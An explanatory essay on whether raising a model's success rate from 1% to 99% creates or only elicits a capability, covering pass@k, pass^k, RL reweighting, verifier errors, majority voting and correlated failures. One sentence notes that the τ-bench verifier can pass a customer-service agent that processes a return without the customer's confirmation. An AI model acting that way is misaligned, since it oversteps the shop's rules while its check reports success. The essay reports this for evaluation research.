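# When an AI model goes from rarely succeeding to reliably succeeding: is that a new capability?

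## What is being asked when a success rate rises from 1 to 99 percent

A large language model is a program that writes text. When connected to tools such as a file search and a command line, it can carry out whole tasks, such as fixing a software bug. Suppose a model fixes a particular bug in 1 run out of 100, and after further training it fixes the same bug in 99 runs out of 100. People who study or use such models disagree about whether it has gained a new capability.

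Some answer yes, because a program that fails 99 times in 100 cannot do the job in any ordinary sense. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, defend a version of this view. They tie capability to the model's chance of solving the particular problem and treat a near-zero chance as a lack of the capability. Others answer that the model had already fixed the bug once, so training only made it do more often what it could do before, which is usually called elicitation. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reserve the word "creation" for training that makes previously unreachable behaviour reachable.

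A third answer is that it depends on why someone is asking. Someone who can run the model 500 times and discard the failures could get a success almost as reliably before the training as after it, though at a higher cost, but someone who will run it only once, on a live system, is much better off after the training. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) take a similar position in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, arguing that performance on a single attempt, performance with retries and repeated success measure different things, and that none of the three scores can replace the others.

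### Why the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time

To generate a reply, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next, and the software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text with that token added. Two runs from the same prompt can start to differ at any token, and they tend to stay different because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

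A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, yet runs can still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 real software issues. In two of them, the model Qwen3-32B worked at temperature 0 on an issue in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched only one file, put the new code in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute differences like these to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests together.

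The success rate is the probability that a single run succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu treat it as a fixed but unknown number for a given task, agent (the model plus the software that gives it tools) and grading method, even though outcomes vary from run to run. Runs can only estimate this number, so one success in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, and 99 successes in 100 with a rate from about 94.6% to 99.97%.

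A model's success rate can change a lot when the setup around it changes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the issues with one scaffold (the software that supports the model) and 34.9% with another. DeepSWE-preview, a different coding model, solved 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. Computing resources can also affect the result. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for coding agents, differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous allotments. "This model has a success rate of 1%" is therefore shorthand for a statement that also names the task, the prompt and the budget, meaning the tokens, time and tools that each run may use.

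The success rate also has to be for a single task, since a benchmark score averages over many. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares an imaginary model that solves every problem half the time with one that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50%. Real agents fall somewhere between. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. But with only six runs, a task with a true success rate of 1% would show up as "always failed" about 94 times in 100.

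### Verifiers, base models and reinforcement learning

A success rate depends on the verifier, which is whatever sorts successes from failures, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a person. A looser verifier would give the same model a higher success rate. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a strict one for Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each. A run succeeds only if the agent produces exactly the required effects and no incorrect extra ones, and a system error counts as a failure. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and their verifier compares the final state of the database with the one correct state. They note that an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's rules by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

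The base model is the model before the training whose effect is in question. Often it has only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward. In the kind of RL that produced most of the evidence on this question, developers pick problems whose results a verifier can check. They sample a group of the model's attempts at each problem, and the verifier marks each attempt right or wrong. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse ones less probable. The cycle repeats with the adjusted model and doesn't require worked solutions.

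The starting success rate matters in this procedure because if every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same mark and the algorithm has no success to reinforce. Dragoi and colleagues sampled 8 attempts per problem in one experiment and 32 in another. At a 1% success rate, a group of 8 contains at least one success only 7.7% of the time, and a group of 32 about 27.5% of the time. So the developers of the bug-fixing model would have had to sample many groups before the algorithm had many successes to reinforce.

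Many developers also add a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the base model. Li and Liu show that, ideally, such training multiplies each response's old probability by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If correct responses get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the odds of success grow by a factor of exp(1/β). A rise from 1% to 99% takes the odds from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which corresponds to a β of about 0.11. Under this formula, a response with zero probability in the base model would stay at zero. Researchers disagree about whether real training only reweights responses in this way or also adds something the base model lacked.

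### One success in k attempts, or k successes in k attempts

Let p be the success rate and k the number of independent attempts at the same task. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The probability that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

Researchers adopted pass@k for code generation, where running the tests identifies the working program among the candidates. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 for work such as customer service, where every customer needs the right result. With eight attempts, the two metrics have the following values:

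| Success rate p | pass@8 (at least one success) | pass^8 (eight successes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | about 1 in 10^16 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | all but certain | 92.3% |

In the middle row, the model succeeds on 50% of attempts, so a batch of eight almost always includes both a success and a failure. A model can therefore have a near-perfect pass@8 and still be too unreliable to trust on a single try. Even at a 99% success rate, about one in 13 batches of eight attempts contains at least one failure.

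Evaluators rarely know p, so they work from recorded runs. They compute the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain at least one success (for pass@k) or only successes (for pass^k). If one of 100 recorded runs succeeded, a random set of eight includes it 8% of the time, close to the 7.7% in the table.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which may not be true. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains that attempts may share a hidden condition, which makes pass^k higher than p^k even though the average success rate is unchanged. In the extreme case, an agent depends on a server that is up on half of all days, and it always succeeds on those days and always fails on the others. Its average success rate is 50%. Eight attempts on the same day all succeed or all fail, so pass@8 and pass^8 are also both 50%, far from the figures in the table.

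### Reliability, consistency and the time horizon

Reliability, in the plain sense, is a high success rate on a task under stated conditions. Consistency is how alike the outcomes of repeated attempts are, whether they succeed or fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. The score is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half the runs succeed. By that formula, the bug-fixing model scores 0.96 both before and after training. If its success rate climbed gradually, its consistency fell to zero at 50 percent and then recovered. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the same project's running scoreboard, notes that an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

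Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness to faults and rewordings, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limited damage when something goes wrong). They treat these as separate from the average success rate, so in their terms the rise from 1% to 99% is a gain in accuracy.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so the horizon describes how difficult the tasks are. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

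### Who needs an answer

For people who use AI at work, how useful a given success rate is depends on whether anyone checks the results. A programmer with a good test suite might get some use out of the bug-fixing model even at 1%, by running it overnight. A company couldn't use an agent that unreliable to change customer accounts unattended, and the Princeton project considers even 90% unacceptable for that kind of work if the remaining failures are unpredictable.

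People who judge whether a model is dangerous have to consider a user who wants the harmful result and may need only one success. They also have to decide what they can conclude from their own tests. If a model's true success rate on a harmful task is 1%, an evaluator who tries it ten times will see ten failures about 90% of the time. Whether the evaluator should then report that the model "cannot" do the task or "rarely does" depends on how one resolves the disagreement about the bug, and so does how much further training the evaluator should allow for.

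Forecasters trying to date a capability need to know whether the rise to 99% created it during training or only elicited what the base model could already do. If training only elicited it, someone counting the base model's rare successes might have predicted it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. High success rates are hard to measure too. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects the 99% horizon to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% ones.

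## Definitions of capability and what each says about the rise

People can agree on every measurement of the bug-fixing model and still disagree about whether a 1% success rate counts as having the capability. Four definitions of capability have shaped the argument, and each depends on a choice of something, such as a budget, a cut-off or a set of test conditions.

### Reachability within a budget

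A model's capabilities could be defined as the outputs in its support, meaning those to which it gives a probability above zero. Training would then create a capability only if it added an output to the support. Li and Liu reject this test as too weak. The last step of a language model's calculation gives some probability to nearly every string of tokens, including correct proofs that no mathematician has found yet, so by this test almost no training could create a capability.

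They use *accessible support* instead: the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling, search and further training. Creation, for them, means enlarging that set. Li and Liu sort the gains from post-training (all the training that follows pretraining) into four regimes, which run from elicitation towards creation:

| Regime | The base model | What produces the gain |
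|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Already shows the behaviour in ordinary sampling, as often with following instructions or keeping to a format | Examples or preferences that make the behaviour steadier |
| Tail reweighting | Rarely succeeds in one attempt, but succeeds somewhere in a large set of attempts | A verifier or reward that picks out the rare successes, which training then makes common |
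| Barrier-crossing discovery | Has to get through a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling seldom keeps intact | Search that keeps several partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, tools, or interaction with an environment |
| Unsupported | Gives the behaviour no probability | New information or a changed learning process, such as more data, stronger pretraining or a different architecture |

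The bug-fixing model falls under tail reweighting. A set of 300 runs of the base model contains at least one complete success about 95% of the time. Li and Liu treat successes from repeated sampling of the base model as the key evidence for this regime. They warn that people easily mistake tail reweighting for creation, because a benchmark score can rise sharply when a reward makes a rare behaviour common.

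They also suggest a fairer comparison for such cases. Suppose developers train one copy of the base model to imitate fixes by human programmers (supervised fine-tuning) and another with RL, and only the RL copy reaches 99%. This doesn't show that RL discovered something, because the human fixes may look nothing like the model's own rare successes. A better comparison is with a copy trained to imitate the base model's own successful runs. Running the base model 10,000 times would yield about 100 of those. If training on them works as well as RL did, the gain came from selecting good runs, not from anything specific to RL.

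Researchers can measure reachability by using pass@k with a large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses this method to estimate the limits of what models can solve before and after RL.

But the answer changes with the computing budget. Someone who can run the base model only eight times will usually see no fix, so the rise looks like creation. Li and Liu accept this. They treat the regimes as relative to a base model, a sampling method, a way of judging success and a computing budget, and they hold that accessible support has no single correct estimate.

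The line between a thin tail and a barrier is blurred for the same reason. Fixing a bug takes several steps, and the chance that a run succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, so statistically a barrier is just a very low success rate. Drawing more samples is enough when the success rate is 1%, but when it is one in ten million, somebody probably has to change how the model generates its attempts.

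Li and Liu's best defence is that RL needs some sampled successes to reinforce, so this difference matters for training wherever exactly the line falls.

### Solvability thresholds

Wang and colleagues define capability by the model's success rate on each problem. If 128 samples contain no success, the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 3/128, or 2.3%, at 95% confidence. They treat problems below that rate as ones the model cannot solve. They set a second threshold at 12.5%, or one in eight, because eight parallel attempts at that rate yield one success on average. Problems above it count as feasible, and problems in between are transitional. The bug-fixing model crosses both thresholds as it goes from 1% to 99%, so by this definition training gave it a new capability.

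Under these cut-offs, a model gains a capability if its success rate rises from 1% to 13%, although it still fails about seven times in eight, but not if the rate rises from 20% to 99%, a change its users would probably notice far more. Wang and colleagues describe the upper threshold as a mark of reliable solvability, meant to screen out lucky guesses, but a model exactly at that threshold, 12.5%, would fail all eight attempts in a batch about a third of the time.

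The lower threshold has a more serious problem. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate after 128 straight failures, and a model can still solve problems whose success rates fall below that 2.3% bound. A problem with a 1% success rate yields 1.28 successes on average in 128 samples, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' description of such problems as having effectively zero probability of a correct answer. The threshold also depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, the same rule gives 0.3%, and the base model's 1% would then be transitional.

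Still, Wang and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a cut-off somewhere. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time has every part of the skill, but it completes the whole chain only 0.24% of the time. If training raises each step to 70%, the chain succeeds 16.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues accept that such training may teach no new knowledge, but they count reliably combining the steps as a capability in its own right. Anyone who says the model could do the whole task all along has to explain what "could" means for a task it completed about once in 400 attempts before that training.

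### How luck can sort identical cases differently

Suppose a base model fixes each of 100 bugs in 1% of runs, and a researcher samples every bug 128 times. The chance of seeing no success on a given bug is 0.99^128, or about 28%. So about 28 bugs will look impossible for the base model, and the other 72 or so will show at least one fix. Then RL raises the success rate on all 100 bugs to 99%. A researcher who asks only whether the base model ever succeeded will report about 28 new capabilities and 72 improvements to old ones, although the success rate rose from 1% to 99% on every bug.

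This can happen in practice because Wang and colleagues sort problems in their experiment by whether the base model had zero successes in 128 samples. Under their definition, by contrast, all 100 bugs start out unsolvable. Chance affects reachability in the same way if the budget is 128 runs.

With 459 samples, the chance of missing a 1% success rate falls to 1%, but a bug with a 0.28% success rate is then as likely to be missed as the 1% bugs were with 128 samples. Whatever the sample size, the label depends on luck for some range of success rates. A researcher can avoid the problem by reporting the estimate and its uncertainty. Zero successes in 128 samples supports "probably below 2.3%", a weaker claim than "cannot".

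### Reliable success when the model tries

In 1976 the philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and still lacks the ability to hit it. Jaster's *Agents' Abilities* (2020) discusses a player much like the bug-fixing model, who hits the bull's eye on every hundredth throw. People usually would not say that this player can hit it, though in some contexts they might.

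Jaster explains the wavering by comparing "able" with "tall". Height comes in degrees, and context determines how much is enough, so a tall two-year-old is not tall for a basketball player. Ability also comes in degrees, depending on how often the agent succeeds and how good the performance is. On Jaster's "success view", an agent has the ability to do something if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do it. Past attempts are only evidence about that proportion, much as recorded runs are only evidence about a model's success rate.

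On this view the rise from 1% to 99% is a large increase in the degree of an ability, and whether the model went from "unable" to "able" depends on the context. Jaster argues against a rival view, on which being able to do something means that doing it is possible in some relevant situation. The rival view counts a weather forecaster who is right 99% of the time and one who is right 55% of the time as equally able, since each is right in some situation. Reachability with a generous budget has the same flaw, because pass@k at k = 1,000 is above 99.99% for both the 1% model and the 99% model.

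Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this tradition to AI. Roughly, a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they take no position on whether models have intentions. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that the model was aiming at the task, and one way to check is to vary the input. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly without adding. Changing 23 to 24 would reveal this, because the model would still answer 57.

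The same check matters for the 99% model. A model that had memorised the fix for one well-known bug would probably produce the same fix after someone moved the fault elsewhere in the code. Its 99% success rate would then be no evidence that it can fix bugs in general. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of test items with similar conditions, such as task type and answer form. Wang and colleagues instead define capability problem by problem, so a memorised fix could pass their thresholds.

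Harding and Sharadin's account also splits a success rate into how often the model attempts the task and how often its attempts succeed. Two base models can therefore have the same 1% success rate for different reasons. One might attempt the fix on every run and fail 99 times in 100. The other might attempt it in only one run in 100, and otherwise explain the bug or ask a question, but succeed nearly every time it tries. Training that takes both models to 99% gives the first a capability it lacked, and only makes the second use one it probably already had.

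Some methods mainly affect one of the two parts. Harding and Sharadin suggest that a few worked examples in the prompt can make a model more likely to attempt the right task, while prompting it to reason step by step makes its attempts more likely to succeed. They think training on human preferences mostly leaves a model able to produce hate speech but makes it much less likely to try.

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that a model succeed reliably under some set of conditions, so an evaluator has to try other prompts and sampling settings before concluding from a 1% success rate that the base model lacks the capability. They also treat the trained model as a different model from the base model, so they compare two models, while others ask what one model gained. If very little training produced reliable success, they count that as indirect evidence that the base model already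 had the capability, and they suggest measuring how hard the capability was to elicit by the amount of computing the training used.

Their account still leaves "reliably" open. They say the threshold depends on the capability, and that for something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. The account also has trouble with a model that never attempts a task under any conditions, since there are no attempts to check. The parallel human case is a coma patient who cannot form the intention to raise an arm. On Jaster's view, the patient lacks the ability to raise it, even if the arm would go up were the patient awake.

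The elicitation side can reply that darts is a misleading comparison. A 1% success rate may be no better than guessing if the answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, but random text would almost never pass the tests for a bug fix. The base model's one success in 100 is therefore strong evidence that it has learned something relevant, even if it applies it badly. Jaster also mentions philosophers who hold that in one ordinary sense people are able to do whatever they actually do. In that sense the base model could fix the bug. Harding and Sharadin think this is the wrong sense for evaluating models, though they grant that it may matter when deciding where to use them.

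### What the network can output and what its algorithm can do

Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random, so it has some chance of writing any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular 50-token bug fix is one in 10^250. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can fix bugs, so "the answer was already in the distribution" means little without a limit on how improbable the answer may be.

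Some people who think RL only elicits capabilities try to draw that limit by separating a neural network from the algorithm it has learned. The network is the arithmetic that produces the token probabilities, and the algorithm is the procedure that training has built into it. For example, a small network that has learned to add has a minute chance of answering "2 + 2" with the name of a colour, but that would be a malfunction, because nothing in its procedure for adding leads to that answer. Similarly, a language model might be forced, one wildly improbable token after another, to write out a proof that its learned procedure could not find. On this view, pretraining builds the algorithm, and RL only makes some of the algorithm's possible results more frequent.

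The rise from 1% to 99% then counts as elicitation, because a fix that appears once in 100 runs is much too frequent to be a series of lucky accidents. The successful run in the Django example also looks like ordinary debugging.

The distinction is harder to apply to rarer successes. A low probability for a particular string doesn't show that the algorithm has broken down. If a model writes 1,000 tokens that each had a 50% chance, the exact text had a probability of about one in 10^301, even though nothing unusual happened. To detect a breakdown, researchers would have to look for individual tokens that the model rated as extremely unlikely, or study what the network computes while it writes. There is no agreed value of k at which pass@k starts measuring accidents instead of the algorithm.

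People who think RL can create capabilities argue that each round samples from the model the previous round produced, so a step that was very unlikely for the base model can become common, which makes the next unlikely step easier to reach. After many rounds, the model may be using a different algorithm, one that isn't limited to what the original could do. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and we can't answer it from the final model's success rate.

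### Common ground and different uses

A non-zero probability of success is not enough for a capability under any of these definitions, and one recorded success does not prove one. The definitions are also compatible with the idea that a base model with a 1% success rate has learned something useful for the task. Even Wang and colleagues, who call the result of training new, think RL produces it by strengthening skills the model already has. At a 99% success rate, the trained model would count as having the capability under all of these definitions, though Harding and Sharadin would first want to rule out memorisation and other coincidences.

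Reachability is most useful to developers deciding whether RL can work on a task, and to evaluators worried about what a little extra training could bring out of a model. Thresholds make sense for someone who has a fixed number of attempts and a way to check them, as long as the threshold is based on that number and not on Wang and colleagues' eight or 128. Harding and Sharadin's account is best for comparing models or describing what a model can do across a range of tasks, and it is the only one of the four that distinguishes a model that fails from one that doesn't try. The distinction between network and algorithm is mainly useful to researchers who study how training changes a model internally.

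A developer who calls a gain "elicitation" or a "new capability" would tell readers more by also giving the success rates before and after, the number of runs behind each, and the budget or cut-off used to choose the label.

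## When repeated attempts can replace reliability

Suppose the owner of the faulty program has only the base model, which fixes the bug in 1% of runs. The owner also has a spare copy of the program for the model to work on, a test suite that passes every correct fix and no incorrect one, and plenty of computing time. If runs succeed or fail independently, the owner can run the model until a fix passes the tests, and will have a working program, as the trained model's owner would.

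Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n runs fail, to 1% and solving for n gives the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p).

| Success rate p | Runs for a 99% chance of a success | Average runs if the owner stops at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 459 | 100 |
| 10% | 44 | 10 |
| 50% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

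For a small success rate p, the number of independent runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is about 4.6/p. Almost all of the reduction in runs comes early in the rise. Training that raises the success rate from 1% to 50% cuts the number of runs from 459 to 7, and continuing to 99% removes only 6 more.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) includes a small example, without a language model, in which the check is perfect and failed attempts only take time. The task is to repair a tiny logic program by choosing AND, OR or XOR at each of seven places, which gives 2,187 possible programs. A checker compares each candidate with the required output on every possible input. One search procedure tries candidates in a fixed order and needs 1,094 checks on average. The other records the inputs on which earlier candidates failed, skips any candidate that would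 also fail on them, and needs about 10. Both can repair all 2,187 programs, so Lu counts the second as a better search that solves no new tasks. But the second never needed more than 35 checks, and with that limit the first would repair only 1.6% of the programs. If a search may edit only four of the seven places, it can reach only 81 programs, however many attempts it makes.

### When the check lets wrong results through

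Real test suites pass some incorrect fixes. Suppose the owner's suite passes every correct fix and 1% of incorrect ones. In 10,000 runs, the base model produces 100 correct fixes and 9,900 incorrect ones, of which 99 pass, so only about half of the accepted fixes are correct. For 99% of them to be correct, the suite could pass only about one in 9,800 incorrect fixes. The original suite is good enough for the trained model, because 99.99% of the trained model's accepted fixes would be correct.

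More attempts don't help with this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of handing in a correct result when the user makes N attempts and picks at random among those the verifier accepts:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, but a/s, the share of accepted results that are correct, does not change. With the sloppy suite, the base model's owner has just over a 50% chance of getting a correct result after 459 attempts, and the chance is no better after a million attempts.

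A verifier that passes all correct results and a fraction f of incorrect ones multiplies the odds that a result is correct by 1/f. Training that takes a model from 1% to 99% success multiplies those odds by 9,801, and a verifier that passes one in 9,801 incorrect results does the same.

Verifiers also reject some correct work. If the suite rejected half of the correct fixes, the owner would need twice as many runs to get a correct one accepted, and only a third of the accepted fixes would be correct. With a single attempt, a filter can lower the success rate. In data that Iyengar analysed, one run of a coding agent solved 32.5% of a set of real software issues. When an AI checker discarded the patches it scored below a fixed threshold, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because some of those patches were correct and there was no second run to replace them.

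A long search can also make an impossible task look possible. If the model can never fix a particular bug and the test suite passes 1% of wrong fixes, 459 runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one wrong fix that passes. A first acceptance that arrives late therefore deserves less trust than one that arrives early. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mining or Synthesis?* with a small model that made up to eight attempts at each maths problem. Their verifier compared only the final answer with a reference answer, so a solution with broken reasoning could pass. Three mathematics PhDs marked 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from. They judged 28% wrong where the first success came on the first or second attempt, 35% where it came on the third or fourth, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. AI judges marking the same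 kind of sample found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the last group.

The false-acceptance rate depends on the model as well as the test. Across 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by the weak Vicuna-7B and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. A developer who measures a test suite's error rate on one model can't assume it will be the same for another.

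One remedy is to check each result more than once. Two independent checks that each pass 1% of wrong fixes would together pass one in 10,000, which is just good enough for the base model. But if a tenth of the wrong fixes that pass the first check also pass the second, only 91% of the accepted fixes would be real. Lu proves that taking the majority of repeated checks on the same candidate reduces the error rate exponentially as checks are added, provided the checks are independent and each is right at least two thirds of the time. Iyengar's data show that AI judges can be far from meeting those conditions. Of 11,015 wrong answers to a set of maths problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped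 less, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

### Voting when there is no check

For many questions, nobody has a way to check the answers. Researchers can count successes on a maths benchmark because they have the answer key, but a user who had the key wouldn't need the model. Dragoi and colleagues give an extreme case, a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. A base model gave the right answer to every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but a user would still have to pick out the right answer from the others.

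When answers can't be checked, the usual substitute is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which takes the most common answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting can recover the correct answer even when only 30% of attempts succeed, if the correct attempts agree and the wrong ones are scattered.

If a model is correct in only 1% of attempts, voting can reliably pick the correct answer only if every wrong answer is rarer. The other 99% of attempts would have to spread over at least 100 different wrong answers. Even then, the correct answer would need roughly 3,200 attempts to have a 99% chance of outvoting a single wrong answer that appears in 0.5% of attempts.

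Wrong answers are much less scattered than that. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) estimated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the Qwen3 models in step-by-step reasoning mode, it was about 0.5 on one set of maths problems, about 0.2 to 0.26 on a harder maths contest, and over 0.74 on multiple-choice questions. This chance can't exceed the share of the most common wrong answer, so even the lowest figure implies that one wrong answer accounts for about a fifth of wrong attempts on an average problem. That answer would beat a correct answer that appears in 1% of attempts by about 20 votes to 1. Switching on reasoning mode, with the same model weights, raised the chance of a match in all ten comparisons. It also made the models wrong less often, so voting did not become less useful overall.

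If a model's most common answer is wrong, taking more votes makes a wrong result more likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers per question from two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss these losses. The average rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, because the questions that gained tended to gain more than the others lost.

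### One-sided and two-sided error

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes a similar distinction between checking and voting. The distinction applies to randomised algorithms, which make some choices by chance and so may answer a yes-or-no question wrongly.

An algorithm has one-sided error if one of its two answers is always right. Katz's *Notes on Complexity Theory* (2011) gives the example of testing whether a complicated arithmetic formula equals zero for all inputs. The algorithm plugs in random numbers. A non-zero result proves that the formula isn't always zero, while a zero result leaves some doubt, which shrinks when the test is repeated with new numbers. Bun's lecture notes *Probabilistic Time Classes, Concentration Inequalities, Error Reduction* (2023), which follow Arora and Barak's textbook chapter *Randomized computation* (2012), show that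 the number of repetitions needed grows in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε, where ε is the chance that one run finds the proof and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With both at 1%, the expression gives 461, almost exactly the number of runs in the bug-fixing case. With a perfect test suite, the owner is in the same position, because a fix that passes is certain to work.

With two-sided error, either answer may be wrong, so no single run proves anything and the user has to take the majority answer from many runs. The number of runs needed grows as ln(1/δ)/ε², where ε is now the margin by which the success rate exceeds one half. To be right 99% of the time, a user needs about 130 runs of an algorithm that is right 60% of the time and about 13,500 runs of one that is right 51% of the time. At 50%, no number of runs is enough, and below 50%, the majority answer is less likely to be right than a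 single run. Katz describes a class of problems, called PP, for which an algorithm only has to be right more than half the time, by any margin. The margin can shrink so fast as problems get larger that, in Katz's words, "amplification does not work here".

A low success rate can be a problem even with one-sided error. The theory allows any fixed positive success rate, because repeated attempts make up the difference. But Bun's notes also show that if the rate only has to be above zero, the class of solvable problems grows to NP, the problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly given a proof, however hard the proof is to find. The random-token model UNIFORM has a one-in-10^250 chance of writing a given bug fix, which is above zero but far too low for repeated attempts to be practical, even with a perfect test suite.

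### Attempts that fail for the same reason

The retry formula can give a badly wrong result when applied to a benchmark average, because the average can hide very different success rates on single tasks. If a model averages 1% over 100 bugs because it fixes each one in 1% of runs, 459 runs per bug would fix about 99 of them. If it averages 1% because it always fixes one bug and never the others, the same number of runs would fix only one.

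In Iyengar's data, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per attempt across 128 maths problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, which shows this unevenness by measuring the share of problems with a success rate of at least τ. For someone who can make 459 attempts per problem and reliably check the answers, Cover@1% is roughly the share of problems within reach.

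Switching to another model helps less than one might expect because models tend to fail on the same problems. Adding a second small model to Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if the two failed independently. Of the 500 real software issues in a public benchmark, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

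Attempts at a single task can also fail for the same reason, as with the agent that depended on a server. If the server is up one day in ten, and the model fixes the bug in 10% of runs on those days and in none on other days, its overall success rate is 1%. But 459 runs on the same day have only a 10% chance of producing a fix, so the owner should spread the runs over many days. An ambiguous instruction is harder to get around, since every run starts from the same text.

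Shared errors hurt voting even more. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) treats N correlated votes as equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than 3.3. Polling different models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

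### Failures that do lasting harm or attract attention

The owner of the faulty program could throw away failed runs because they only touched a spare copy. On the live system, a failed run might delete customer records. Let h be the share of failed runs that do lasting damage. If the owner stops at the first fix or the first damage, the chance that the fix comes first is

p / (p + (1 − p)h).

The calculation has the same form as the one for a leaky test suite and gives the same numbers. If 1% of failures do damage, the base model has about an even chance of fixing the bug before breaking something. For a 99% chance, no more than about one failure in 9,800 could do damage. The trained model has a 99.99% chance even if 1% of its failures do damage.

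Often the owner can avoid the risk by letting the model work on a copy and moving a result to the live system only after checking it. This works for code and documents but not for phone calls or payments, which take effect before anyone can check them.

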